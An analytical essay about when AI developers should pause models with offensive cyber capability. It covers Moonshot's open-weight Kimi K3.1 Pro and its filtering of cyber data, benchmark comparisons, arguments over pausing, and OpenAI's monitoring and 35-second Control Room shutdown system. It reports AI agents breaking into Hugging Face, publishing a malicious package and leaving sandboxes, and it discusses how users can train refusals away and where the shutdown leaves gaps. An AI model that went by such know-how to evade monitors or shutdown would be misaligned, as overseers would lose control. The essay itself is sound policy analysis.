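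### Why a pause has to come before publication

Anthropic controlled access to Fable 5, so in June it could switch the model off within hours and later bring it back with a new classifier.

When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer can't see what they ask, and the developer's misuse classifiers work only if the user installs them. Refusals are part of the weights, but a user can train them away. People who host a model themselves can therefore get around its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaks, as CAISI noted when it assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

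Moonshot can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it. Its last chance to change its mind was therefore between 24 October and 4 November, when it offered the model only through its own apps and API.

Moonshot keeps a little influence through the licence. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, anyone may modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. Such an agreement could require a large host to monitor its customers, but it would not affect a criminal who runs the model on a few rented servers.

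The model's size is a bigger obstacle for casual attackers. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. That is far too large for a home computer, but a state hacking team could run it.

### What Moonshot removed

The Indian Express reported that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and RL environments while trying to keep general coding skill. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that Moonshot had found vulnerability-research tasks in its RL environments and cyber material in its mid-training data. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and RL in which a developer trains the model on more carefully chosen text.

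One clear advantage of removing a capability over adding safeguards is that users cannot simply switch the protection off. But removal also takes the capability away from defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital that wants to check its ageing scanner software now gets a weaker tool from Moonshot, whereas Anthropic could give selected defenders Mythos Preview at full strength.

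To measure the effect, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot made both comparisons itself, and nobody outside the company had verified the results when they were announced.

### What a difference of 9.5 points can show

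The filtered model solved about nine-tenths as many problems as the unfiltered one, and its failure rate was twice as high (19.0% versus 9.5%). Neither comparison measures how much less dangerous the filtered model is.

How much the 9.5-point drop matters depends on which problems the filtered model failed, which an average score doesn't show. If the failures were mostly bad luck, an attacker could try again. With an independent 81% chance of success each time, at least one of two attempts would succeed in about 96% of cases (1 − 0.19²), which is better than the unfiltered model's score on one attempt. But if the filtering removed the ability to solve the hardest problems, further attempts might not help, and the loss would matter more than 9.5 points suggests.

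The test also seems to be very small. IT之家 reprints Moonshot's results, which include scores of 85.7% and 57.1% for two other developers' models. All four scores match whole numbers of problems out of 21, with 19 for the unfiltered version, 17 for K3.1 Pro, and 18 and 12 for the others. A much larger test would usually produce some scores that fall between these fractions. If the test does have 21 problems, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer than the unfiltered version, and two equally skilled models could differ by that much through luck. Moonshot's figures are therefore weak evidence that the filtering had any effect, though they are compatible with a large one.

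Moonshot also reported results on two public benchmarks that OpenAI had used earlier: ExploitBench, which covers flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, and ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in. The reprinted table has no column for the unfiltered version, so it doesn't show how filtering affected results on these harder tests.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal test |
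|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | no score |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | no score |

K3.1 Pro trails the three closed models on both public tests, which supports Moonshot's claim that its cyber ability is below theirs. But it beats GLM-5.3 on all three tests, by 20 points on ExploitBench. Even after Moonshot weakened it, K3.1 Pro may have been one of the best hacking models that anyone could download.

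### Whether someone could restore the skill

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. The licence permits it, and a user could try to teach K3.1 Pro what Moonshot left out. How hard that is depends partly on when Moonshot did the filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2026) found that leaving dangerous material out of pretraining made open-weight models more resistant to tampering. Safeguards added after pretraining are generally easier to undo.

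Moonshot appears to have filtered later than that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Whatever K3 learned about software flaws during pretraining is therefore probably still in K3.1 Pro. Someone who trained the model on suitable exercises would be strengthening a skill it partly has, which should be easier than teaching it from nothing.

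The research also concerned biological knowledge, where omitting certain facts can leave a real gap. Hacking depends more on general programming ability, as it did with Mythos Preview, and Moonshot left that ability in K3.1 Pro. A model that lacks a fact about a software flaw can still use that fact if the attacker pastes it into the prompt.

Cost offers some protection, because few criminal groups could pay for the large computing cluster needed to run RL on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But a better-funded group has to restore the skill only once, and if it publishes the result, everyone else can download it. Moonshot could have estimated this risk before publishing the weights by giving a team a fixed budget to restore the skill and reporting the score the team reached.

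### What outsiders have measured

Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and it released them on Hugging Face that day. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November, which was already the date in China.

The main outside measurement of K3.1 Pro so far is of its usefulness as an agent. Agent Arena, a public ranking based on real users' sessions, placed it first among open-weight models and 13th overall, IT之家 reported. K3 had scored 4.5% below the average model at running commands reliably, while K3.1 Pro scored 7.9% above it. This reliability helps a programmer repair a website, but it could also help an attacker who has broken into a network and needs to run one command after another.

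The available outside cyber tests are of Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of that model, which became available on 16 July with its weights due by 27 July. The Decoder reported that K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at building exploits. It speculated that Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, which would have included few examples of advanced hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block them. If so, K3 had an accidental version of the gap that Moonshot later tried to create on purpose.

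Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found clear progress among open models. K3 kept track of long attacks across several systems and recovered from failed approaches in a set of challenges, none of which GLM-5.2 had solved. K3 had no confirmed successes on Irregular's harder FrontierCyber tasks.

The best estimate of how far open models lag behind comes from AISI, which in July reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, gives the details. On 70 tests of specific cyber skills, GLM-5.2 scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The gap was somewhat longer in simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out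 a whole attack.

AISI compared only two open models and counted from the closed models' release dates. Closed developers often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, so their real lead is longer. Still, an open model released in early November with the usual lag would match closed models released between April and early July. That range includes Mythos Preview, so the lag limits how much time a leading company gains by pausing. Only outside tests could show whether Moonshot's filtering put K3.1 Pro further behind.

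### A release condition that rises with the frontier

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If this is treated as a release condition, it compares a new model with the best existing model anywhere. It doesn't set a level of capability that the company considers too dangerous regardless of what other models can do.

Moonshot's condition was easy to meet in October because Astra was well ahead. The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro might well have met it too, so Moonshot may have done more than the condition required.

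Attackers don't have free access to the best closed models, so what they can use is closer to the best open-weight model. Suppose the best open-weight model can complete a one-hour hacking task and the best closed model a ten-hour task. A company could release an open-weight model that can complete a nine-hour task and truthfully say that it had not extended the absolute frontier, but criminals could then attempt tasks nine times as long as before.

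Capability could also keep rising while every developer meets the condition. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate holds and open models trail by the same 4.7 months, the best open model can do one-hour tasks when the best closed model can do two-hour tasks. A year later, the figures are about six hours and twelve. The open developer has met the condition with every release, but its models can now do tasks nearly six times as long, because the condition limits only the ratio between open and closed models and the closed companies set the pace.

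A stricter version would compare each model with the best open-weight model, since attackers can already use that. K3.1 Pro might have failed it, given its lead over GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, one of the two other models in Moonshot's internal test, scored higher than K3.1 Pro there, but it has no score on either public exploit benchmark in the same table.

Even the stricter condition would depend on the least careful developer. If one company published a model that could break into hospitals unaided, every other company could publish an equally capable one. Moonshot could limit this problem by adding a fixed ceiling on capability. For example, it could publish weights only if an outside tester found that the model could not complete a particular simulated attack, whatever other companies had published.

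### China's draft export controls

Eight days before Moonshot's announcement, China's government proposed rules that could affect such a release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the commerce and science ministries want to add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export control list. The rules would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

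The draft bans the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restricts AI-assisted tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry's concern that such technology could help attack critical infrastructure, defence industries or core government systems. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that can also write malware.

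The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that another part of the draft would restrict core technology for models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. The restriction would also cover models among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. K3.1 Pro is large enough, but whether it was trained on important data is not public.

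A licence requirement would apply at the right time, before the weights are released, but the draft loses much of that advantage. It excludes technology already in the public domain, and exports that involve open-source development could get automatic licences, for which a company would only have to register. The published accounts mention no cyber test requirement for such a licence.

The registration requirement took effect immediately, so it was in force when Moonshot published the weights. But ChinaTalk notes that the government has not settled what counts as exporting an AI model, and the published accounts do not show whether Moonshot had to register. The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) reported that the public consultation would end on 15 November and a final version would follow. Stricter final rules could stop the weights of a later Kimi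 model from leaving China, but they could not recall the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

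## The arguments for and against pausing

The fact that Moonshot cannot recall K3.1 Pro does not by itself show that it should have paused. The full case for pausing a model with offensive cyber capability has four premises:

- The model adds materially to what attackers can do, or to the damage the model can do without permission.
- The present safeguards do not offset that danger.
- Somebody will use the time gained to close the gap.
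- The harm from going ahead is harder to undo than the delay.

A pause prevents no harm if the model gives attackers no new capability or if its safeguards already contain the danger. Otherwise, the same danger returns when the pause ends unless someone uses the time to reduce it.

### How well the premises hold up

Claude Mythos Preview clearly added offensive capability, because it was far better than its predecessor at building exploits. The technique Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 apparently exposed no new capability, since every other model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit.

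Developers may learn late how much a model adds. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies were struggling to measure everything their models could do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A month later, he wrote that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* noted that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, but that the timing does not prove a connection. Still, a company that has recently underestimated its models should be slow to conclude that the next one adds little.

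It is harder for outsiders to judge whether safeguards offset the danger. When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", Axios reported. Anthropic was still saying then that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but it had disclosed a pause by the end of the month.

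The premise that somebody will use the time gained by a pause has the least support from these cases. OpenAI did build the protections on its list before it restarted its largest training run. But it had ended its short interruption of cyber tests in early July before its leaders understood the problem, and the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws grew during the months that Project Glasswing gave defenders.

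Amodei wrote in September that he had always asked advocates of a pause what they would do with the extra time. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A six-week pause is a small fraction of that time. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of setting the length of a delay in advance, according to Axios. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment would determine how long such efforts last.

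The comparison between harm and delay depends on what the developer wants to do. A developer cannot take back published weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but that would not have recovered patient records an attacker had already used it to steal. Delay can also do lasting harm. If a hospital would have used the new model to find a flaw in June, and criminals exploit that flaw in July, ending the pause in August does not help the hospital. The premise therefore holds only when a pause prevents more harm than it causes.

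### Rivals will soon have the same capability

Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* (August 2026) that OpenAI had begun earlier that year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since published open-weight models that were only a few months behind. In September he said that many models might be able to break into a company's production systems within perhaps six months (Exame, *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'*, 2026).

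If he is right, no single developer can keep the capability from attackers for long. A developer that paused would lose sales and annoy customers, and a few months later attackers would be using another developer's model.

But a few months is long enough to install a patch that already exists, and often long enough to write one. Brockman himself concluded that defenders must hurry, and he did not suggest that OpenAI should drop its restrictions because others would catch up. A developer can also slow its rivals somewhat by withholding a model, because rivals can train their own models on the answers of a released one.

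The objection is much stronger against long pauses. If an open-weight model with the same skills appears in the fifth month of a pause, withholding the first model no longer keeps those skills from attackers. Withholding it can still prevent harm if it is cheaper or more reliable to use, but the developer would have to show that the difference matters.

### Defenders lose a tool they need

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He writes, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that defenders will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. OpenAI's Greg Brockman made a similar point in a CNBC interview, reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*. He said defenders can use the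 same tools as attackers to find flaws first and fix them, which gives defenders "an upper hand".

Brockman says he asked an OpenAI model to check the security of his personal website, a simple site where he expected few problems. In about 15 minutes, it found 13 issues. One was that he had not configured the records that stop people from forging emails from his address. He thought many of the issues were harmless on their own, but an attacker might have combined them with other flaws. The model then fixed them in about an hour.

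Brockman did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could already buy. Most organisations could get similar help today, so withholding the next model does them little harm until they have used the current ones. Several of the ten steps he recommends, such as working through the vulnerabilities a company already knows about, need no new model.

Defenders also keep their advantage only if they get the model before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October, describes their current advantage as "meaningful but potentially temporary". A general release gives both sides the model on the same day. The security company 7AI argues that attackers can then move faster, because they can run agents freely and keep whatever works, while defenders are accountable for every conclusion an agent reaches. 7AI sells security agents and benefits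 from urgency, but the slow patching under Project Glasswing is consistent with its account.

Security specialists outside the AI companies disagree about how much defenders would lose from a pause. Nick Mo thought the limits on Astra would mainly hurt defenders. Patrick Garrity found that Claude often rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did, which suggests that a stronger model can also waste defenders' time. A better search tool may only add to the backlog of a volunteer who already has 300 unread reports.

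The defenders' argument is therefore a good reason to give defenders access, but it does little to support general release. Its proponents' best objection to limited access is that whoever chooses the defenders will probably overlook many small organisations. Pachocki himself warned that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

### A six-week pause in numbers

A simple calculation with invented values shows how much depends on what happens during a pause. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and a rival will release an equally capable model without safeguards in five months, or about 22 weeks.

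One flaw that stays open for one week after attackers get the capability counts as one flaw-week of exposure. If *N* flaws are open when attackers get the capability and defenders patch *r* per week, the last flaw closes after *N*/*r* weeks. On average, *N*/2 flaws are open during that time, so the total exposure is *N*²/(2*r*) flaw-weeks.

Defenders patch 50 flaws a week when everyone has the model and 30 when only vetted defenders have it, because there are fewer of them. When nobody has it, they patch none of these flaws. The table also includes a slower and a faster patching rate, but vetted defenders always patch 60% as many flaws as all defenders would if everyone had the model.

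| Developer's choice | Slow: 10 a week (6 with limited access) | Medium: 50 a week (30) | Fast: 100 a week (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Full stop for six weeks, then release to everyone | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Defenders only for six weeks, then release to everyone | 46,500 | 6,700 | 2,000 |
| Full stop for six weeks to repair safeguards, then a safeguarded release | 40,900 | 2,700 | about 10 |
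| Defenders only until the rival's release | 37,700 | 1,200 | 0 |

A full pause only delays the exposure if nobody uses the time to find and fix flaws. After a six-week pause, for example, attackers would get the model in week 6 instead of week 0, but they would find the same 1,000 flaws and have just as long to exploit each one.

A full stop reduces exposure if the developer uses it to repair the safeguards. In the fourth row, the repaired safeguards keep attackers from using the model's cyber skills until the rival's release in week 22. They also block some legitimate security work, so defenders patch at the limited rate. At the medium rate, defenders fix 480 flaws in those 16 weeks, and total exposure falls by 73%. This result assumes that the safeguards hold, and most of the benefit disappears if someone publishes a jailbreak in week 7.

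Limited access does better than either an immediate release or a full pause, because defenders can start work before attackers get the model. At the medium rate, six weeks of limited access cuts exposure by a third. The developer can also give defenders the model on the first day and repair the safeguards before releasing it to everyone else. At the medium rate, that reduces exposure to 1,200 flaw-weeks, the same as restricting the model to defenders until the rival's release, but ordinary customers can start using it in week 6.

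At the slow rate, where vetted defenders start by patching 0.6% per week, six weeks of limited access reduces exposure by only 7%. Real patching may be closer to this rate. Open-source maintainers were completing about three patches a day, which fixed roughly 0.5% of Anthropic's November backlog each week. When patching is this slow, a developer could reduce exposure more by paying people to write patches than by extending the pause another week.

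Withholding the model can also make matters worse. Suppose attackers have already stolen a copy of the weights, and defenders have nothing comparable. At the medium rate, immediate release to everyone still results in 10,000 flaw-weeks. Six weeks of limited access now results in about 12,200, because fewer defenders are patching while attackers use the model. A full stop results in 16,000. If attackers instead have an equivalent open-weight model, defenders can use it too, and the developer's pause makes much less difference.

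The calculation doesn't reflect that some flaws matter far more than others, that programmers keep adding new ones, or that attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw on machines that haven't installed it. It also leaves out everything else customers would have done with the model during those six weeks.

### A withheld product can still do damage inside the company

The July break-ins showed that withholding a product may reassure the public while the company's riskiest activities continue. It also keeps outside researchers from finding faults the developer missed. Exame quoted Brockman as saying that OpenAI had to raise its standards for evaluation and development.

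This is a good objection to relying on a release pause alone. But selling the model would not make the tests safer, and it would add the risk that customers misuse it. The developer has to stop or secure each dangerous activity separately. It can get outside scrutiny by giving access to researchers rather than to everyone.

### Vague thresholds and promises a company can rewrite

A rule that requires a pause at a certain capability is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this problem is hard to solve, because what counts as an advanced capability today may become a common defensive practice later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, states that the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will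 then be needed.

Even a precise threshold would not bind a company that can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the change, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out of its commitments. Another argued that nobody has really committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time.

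Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change and accepted significant responsibility for it, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The old text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence of the wording, but it also confirms the critics' point that outsiders should not have relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments and now prefers aspirational goals.

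Pauses do not always need precise thresholds. OpenAI slowed work on Astra without settling what "many" hardened systems meant, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview though no rule required it. A threshold matters more when a company does not want to pause, which is also when a vague one fails. The usual remedy is to have someone outside the company interpret the threshold. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

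thezvi doubts that audits would have much force against an unwilling company. As an example of how a company can satisfy a law on paper, he says Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California's law alongside the policy it uses itself. He also reports that the evaluators now working inside AI companies have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

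### Warnings that sell products

Companies that warn about AI-enabled attacks also sell tools against them. Bruce Schneier's complaint about Project Glasswing could also apply to OpenAI. Brockman's essay shared its title with an online keynote that OpenAI advertised to businesses in *Intelligence at Work*. Viewers had to fill in a registration form, and the keynote took place on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra. Brockman recommends OpenAI's coding agent, its security plugin and its programme for trusted defenders, though he says competitors offer plenty of alternatives. By late November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* was describing cybersecurity as a direction for the company.

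Financial interests also affect how people read Anthropic's warnings. Alongside Amodei's call for a slowdown, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion. A commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that people could discuss the weaker policy at length without mentioning how much money its defenders stood to make. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulations that favour it.

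A company can profit from a true warning, so it is more useful to ask which parts of the warning outsiders have checked than whether the company benefits from it. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in itself, before OpenAI knew about it, and AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and Astra. The evidence is weaker for claims that only the developer can check, such as the severity of flaws it keeps secret or how much a pause has cost it, so suspicion of marketing is a stronger reason to doubt those claims.

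The concern about incumbents is partly justified. Limited access gave some of the world's richest technology companies a head start, and a small developer may struggle to afford the monitoring and outside reviews that a large one can pay for. Anthropic says that whoever decides which developers must submit safety analyses should try to avoid creating unnecessary work for smaller ones. That would help a startup with a weak model, but one whose model can break into banks would need the same safeguards as Anthropic, regardless of cost.

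### The influence that comes with a lead

Amodei thinks a company spreads good practice most effectively when it is in the lead, and a company that pauses may lose its lead. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

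He also acknowledges two weaknesses in this argument. A company keeps some of its influence when it is not in front, so a pause would only reduce it. Being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi adds that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the chance to spread those standards is a poor reason to keep the lead and speed up the field.

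A pause can also protect a company's lead by helping it keep its researchers. Freedman told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused in August. Several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, had already left. A company that cannot keep such people will find it harder to build its next model safely, and perhaps to build it at all.

### Could a pause by one developer make the world less safe?

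Anthropic gave a stronger version of the competition argument when it dropped its pledge. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safety measures while others went ahead without strong protections. It said the developers with the weakest protections would then "set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

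Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Whether it would happen depends on rivals' safeguards, the size of the lead, what the developer stops, and whether others follow.

The harm from users switching to a rival during a pause depends on the rival's safeguards. If they are as good as the pausing developer's, the switch does little harm. Suppose instead that the careful developer blocks 99% of harmful requests and a rival with an equally capable model blocks half. Attackers will choose the rival's model whether or not the careful developer pauses, so the pause gives them nothing new. Any harm has to come from honest customers switching as well, which gives the rival more money and influence. This could happen, but it would probably take longer than a six-week pause.

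A developer that pauses may lose its lead to a rival, depending on how large the lead is. A developer that is five months ahead and pauses for six weeks is still about three and a half months ahead, while one that is only a month ahead falls behind. Even then, the best model available in week 6 is less capable than the one the developer would have built by that time without pausing, so the pause has slowed progress at the frontier. It would speed up progress only if it encouraged the rival to move faster.

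The warning that a pause would hinder safety research applies mainly to long halts in training or internal use. When a company only withholds a model from release, its researchers can still study it. OpenAI gave safety work priority when it moved workloads into more secure environments, so even a broader pause does not have to stop that research.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies copy each other's safety measures. thezvi notes that OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access for outside evaluators. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November while Anthropic was holding models back. Companies seem more willing to copy an easy commitment than to give up a launch.

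OpenAI's slowdown in August is the closest thing to a test of whether a company that pauses loses its position to a less careful one. Axios thought it might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks later and had not visibly lost its position. Anthropic, however, believed it had lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos. These cases suggest that a company that is ahead can pause briefly without falling behind, but they provide no evidence about a year-long pause.

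Anthropic's policy allows a unilateral pause in more circumstances than the argument suggests. Its commitment to delay while it has a significant lead applies only to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model that is only very good at hacking would not trigger it. But an April revision clarified that the company may also pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic now says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

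In September, Infobae objected that Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let outsiders monitor it, and that any slowdown depended on others. Coordination between companies, for example, would need an exemption from US antitrust law. That criticism became less convincing in November, when Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed its next pretraining run and held back some releases on its own. The company evidently believes some pauses are worthwhile even if its rivals continue.

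Amodei worries that longer pauses would let authoritarian states such as China get ahead. thezvi agrees with him that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks the lead is even larger than Amodei does. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. If Amodei would still oppose it, competition is not his decisive reason, and the debate should focus on his other two reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out that it couldn't.

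A pause that includes everyone needs governments, and Karnofsky doubts that they are ready. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, he writes that things might be different if there were strong political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as necessary. Without that will, he fears that "overreaching" could be harmful. A commenter replied that AI companies help determine whether the political will exists, and that Amodei could strengthen it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

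## Who can order a pause and how a company carries it out

In 2026, most pauses began inside a company, so staff needed to know in advance which of them could stop what. METR found that all twelve frontier safety policies published by the end of 2025 included some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders. The policies differ in who recommends, makes and can overrule a decision.

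### Decision rights at three companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews test results and recommends safeguards. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and so determine what the tests look for. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision.

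Fortune (2025) reported that a four-person committee of OpenAI's board, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can overrule leadership and halt a release it considers unsafe. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done so. He sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company but is only an observer on the company's own board. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations.

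It is less clear who carries out the assessments the advisory group relies on. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. The policy did not specify what would happen if the two executives disagreed.

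That division of roles applies to decisions made under the policy, which did not include the decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 requires a pause in fewer cases, so more of Anthropic's future pauses will probably also be decided outside the policy.

Google DeepMind has internal governance bodies review safety cases. The February 2025 version of its framework listed three councils that might approve the response to an alert, joined by "and/or", so a researcher who thought a model should be paused might not know which council to ask.

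| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, with its safety committee | Who carries out the assessments; who approved the August restart |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | The board; the Trust only indirectly, by choosing directors | Who wins if the two executives disagree; who decides on pauses outside the policy |
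| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and write the safety case | Internal governance bodies | Not specified | Which body has the final word |

All these arrangements work for release decisions, which executives can consider for days, but they are too slow if an agent is breaking out of a sandbox overnight.

### Stopping one job

OpenAI introduced a rule for single jobs in August. According to OpenAI, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

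OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the job.

This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. During the June security alert, the on-call staff knew that agents were using a message board and saw no need to stop the run. Under the new rule, a highest-priority alert would have required them to show that nothing was wrong.

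The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time. OpenAI's wording is weaker, because staff still have to stop the run themselves. It also doesn't specify what happens if the security team wants to stop a run and the research team, which may have spent weeks preparing it, does not.

In November, OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out the decision. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how the system, called Control Room, works:

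1. A researcher's job requests a unique ID. A job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If someone has ended the job, Control Room refuses and the model produces nothing more.

The last step takes at most 35 seconds, because the software stores recent permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this default already covered research on frontier models in November and would soon cover the rest. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

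An agent could continue for about an hour after monitoring first detects a problem: 30 minutes until the alert, 30 minutes for staff to respond and 35 seconds for the shutdown. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face break-in, which lasted days, but too slow for the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, which ran on 15 systems in about an hour. The Insider reports that a monitoring model can send the stop command, so OpenAI could let software stop the clearest cases without waiting for staff.

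Control Room cuts off the model's output, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process itself may keep running. A script an agent has already started on somebody else's server would also keep running. So staff still have to close network connections and revoke passwords. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system, or figures on how often it has ended jobs and how many of those were false alarms.

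OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between jobs. The Next Web reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors. If the share were a quarter, monitoring would use about 5% of the total. Monitoring lets the company stop one faulty job and leave the others running.

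### What must be ready beforehand

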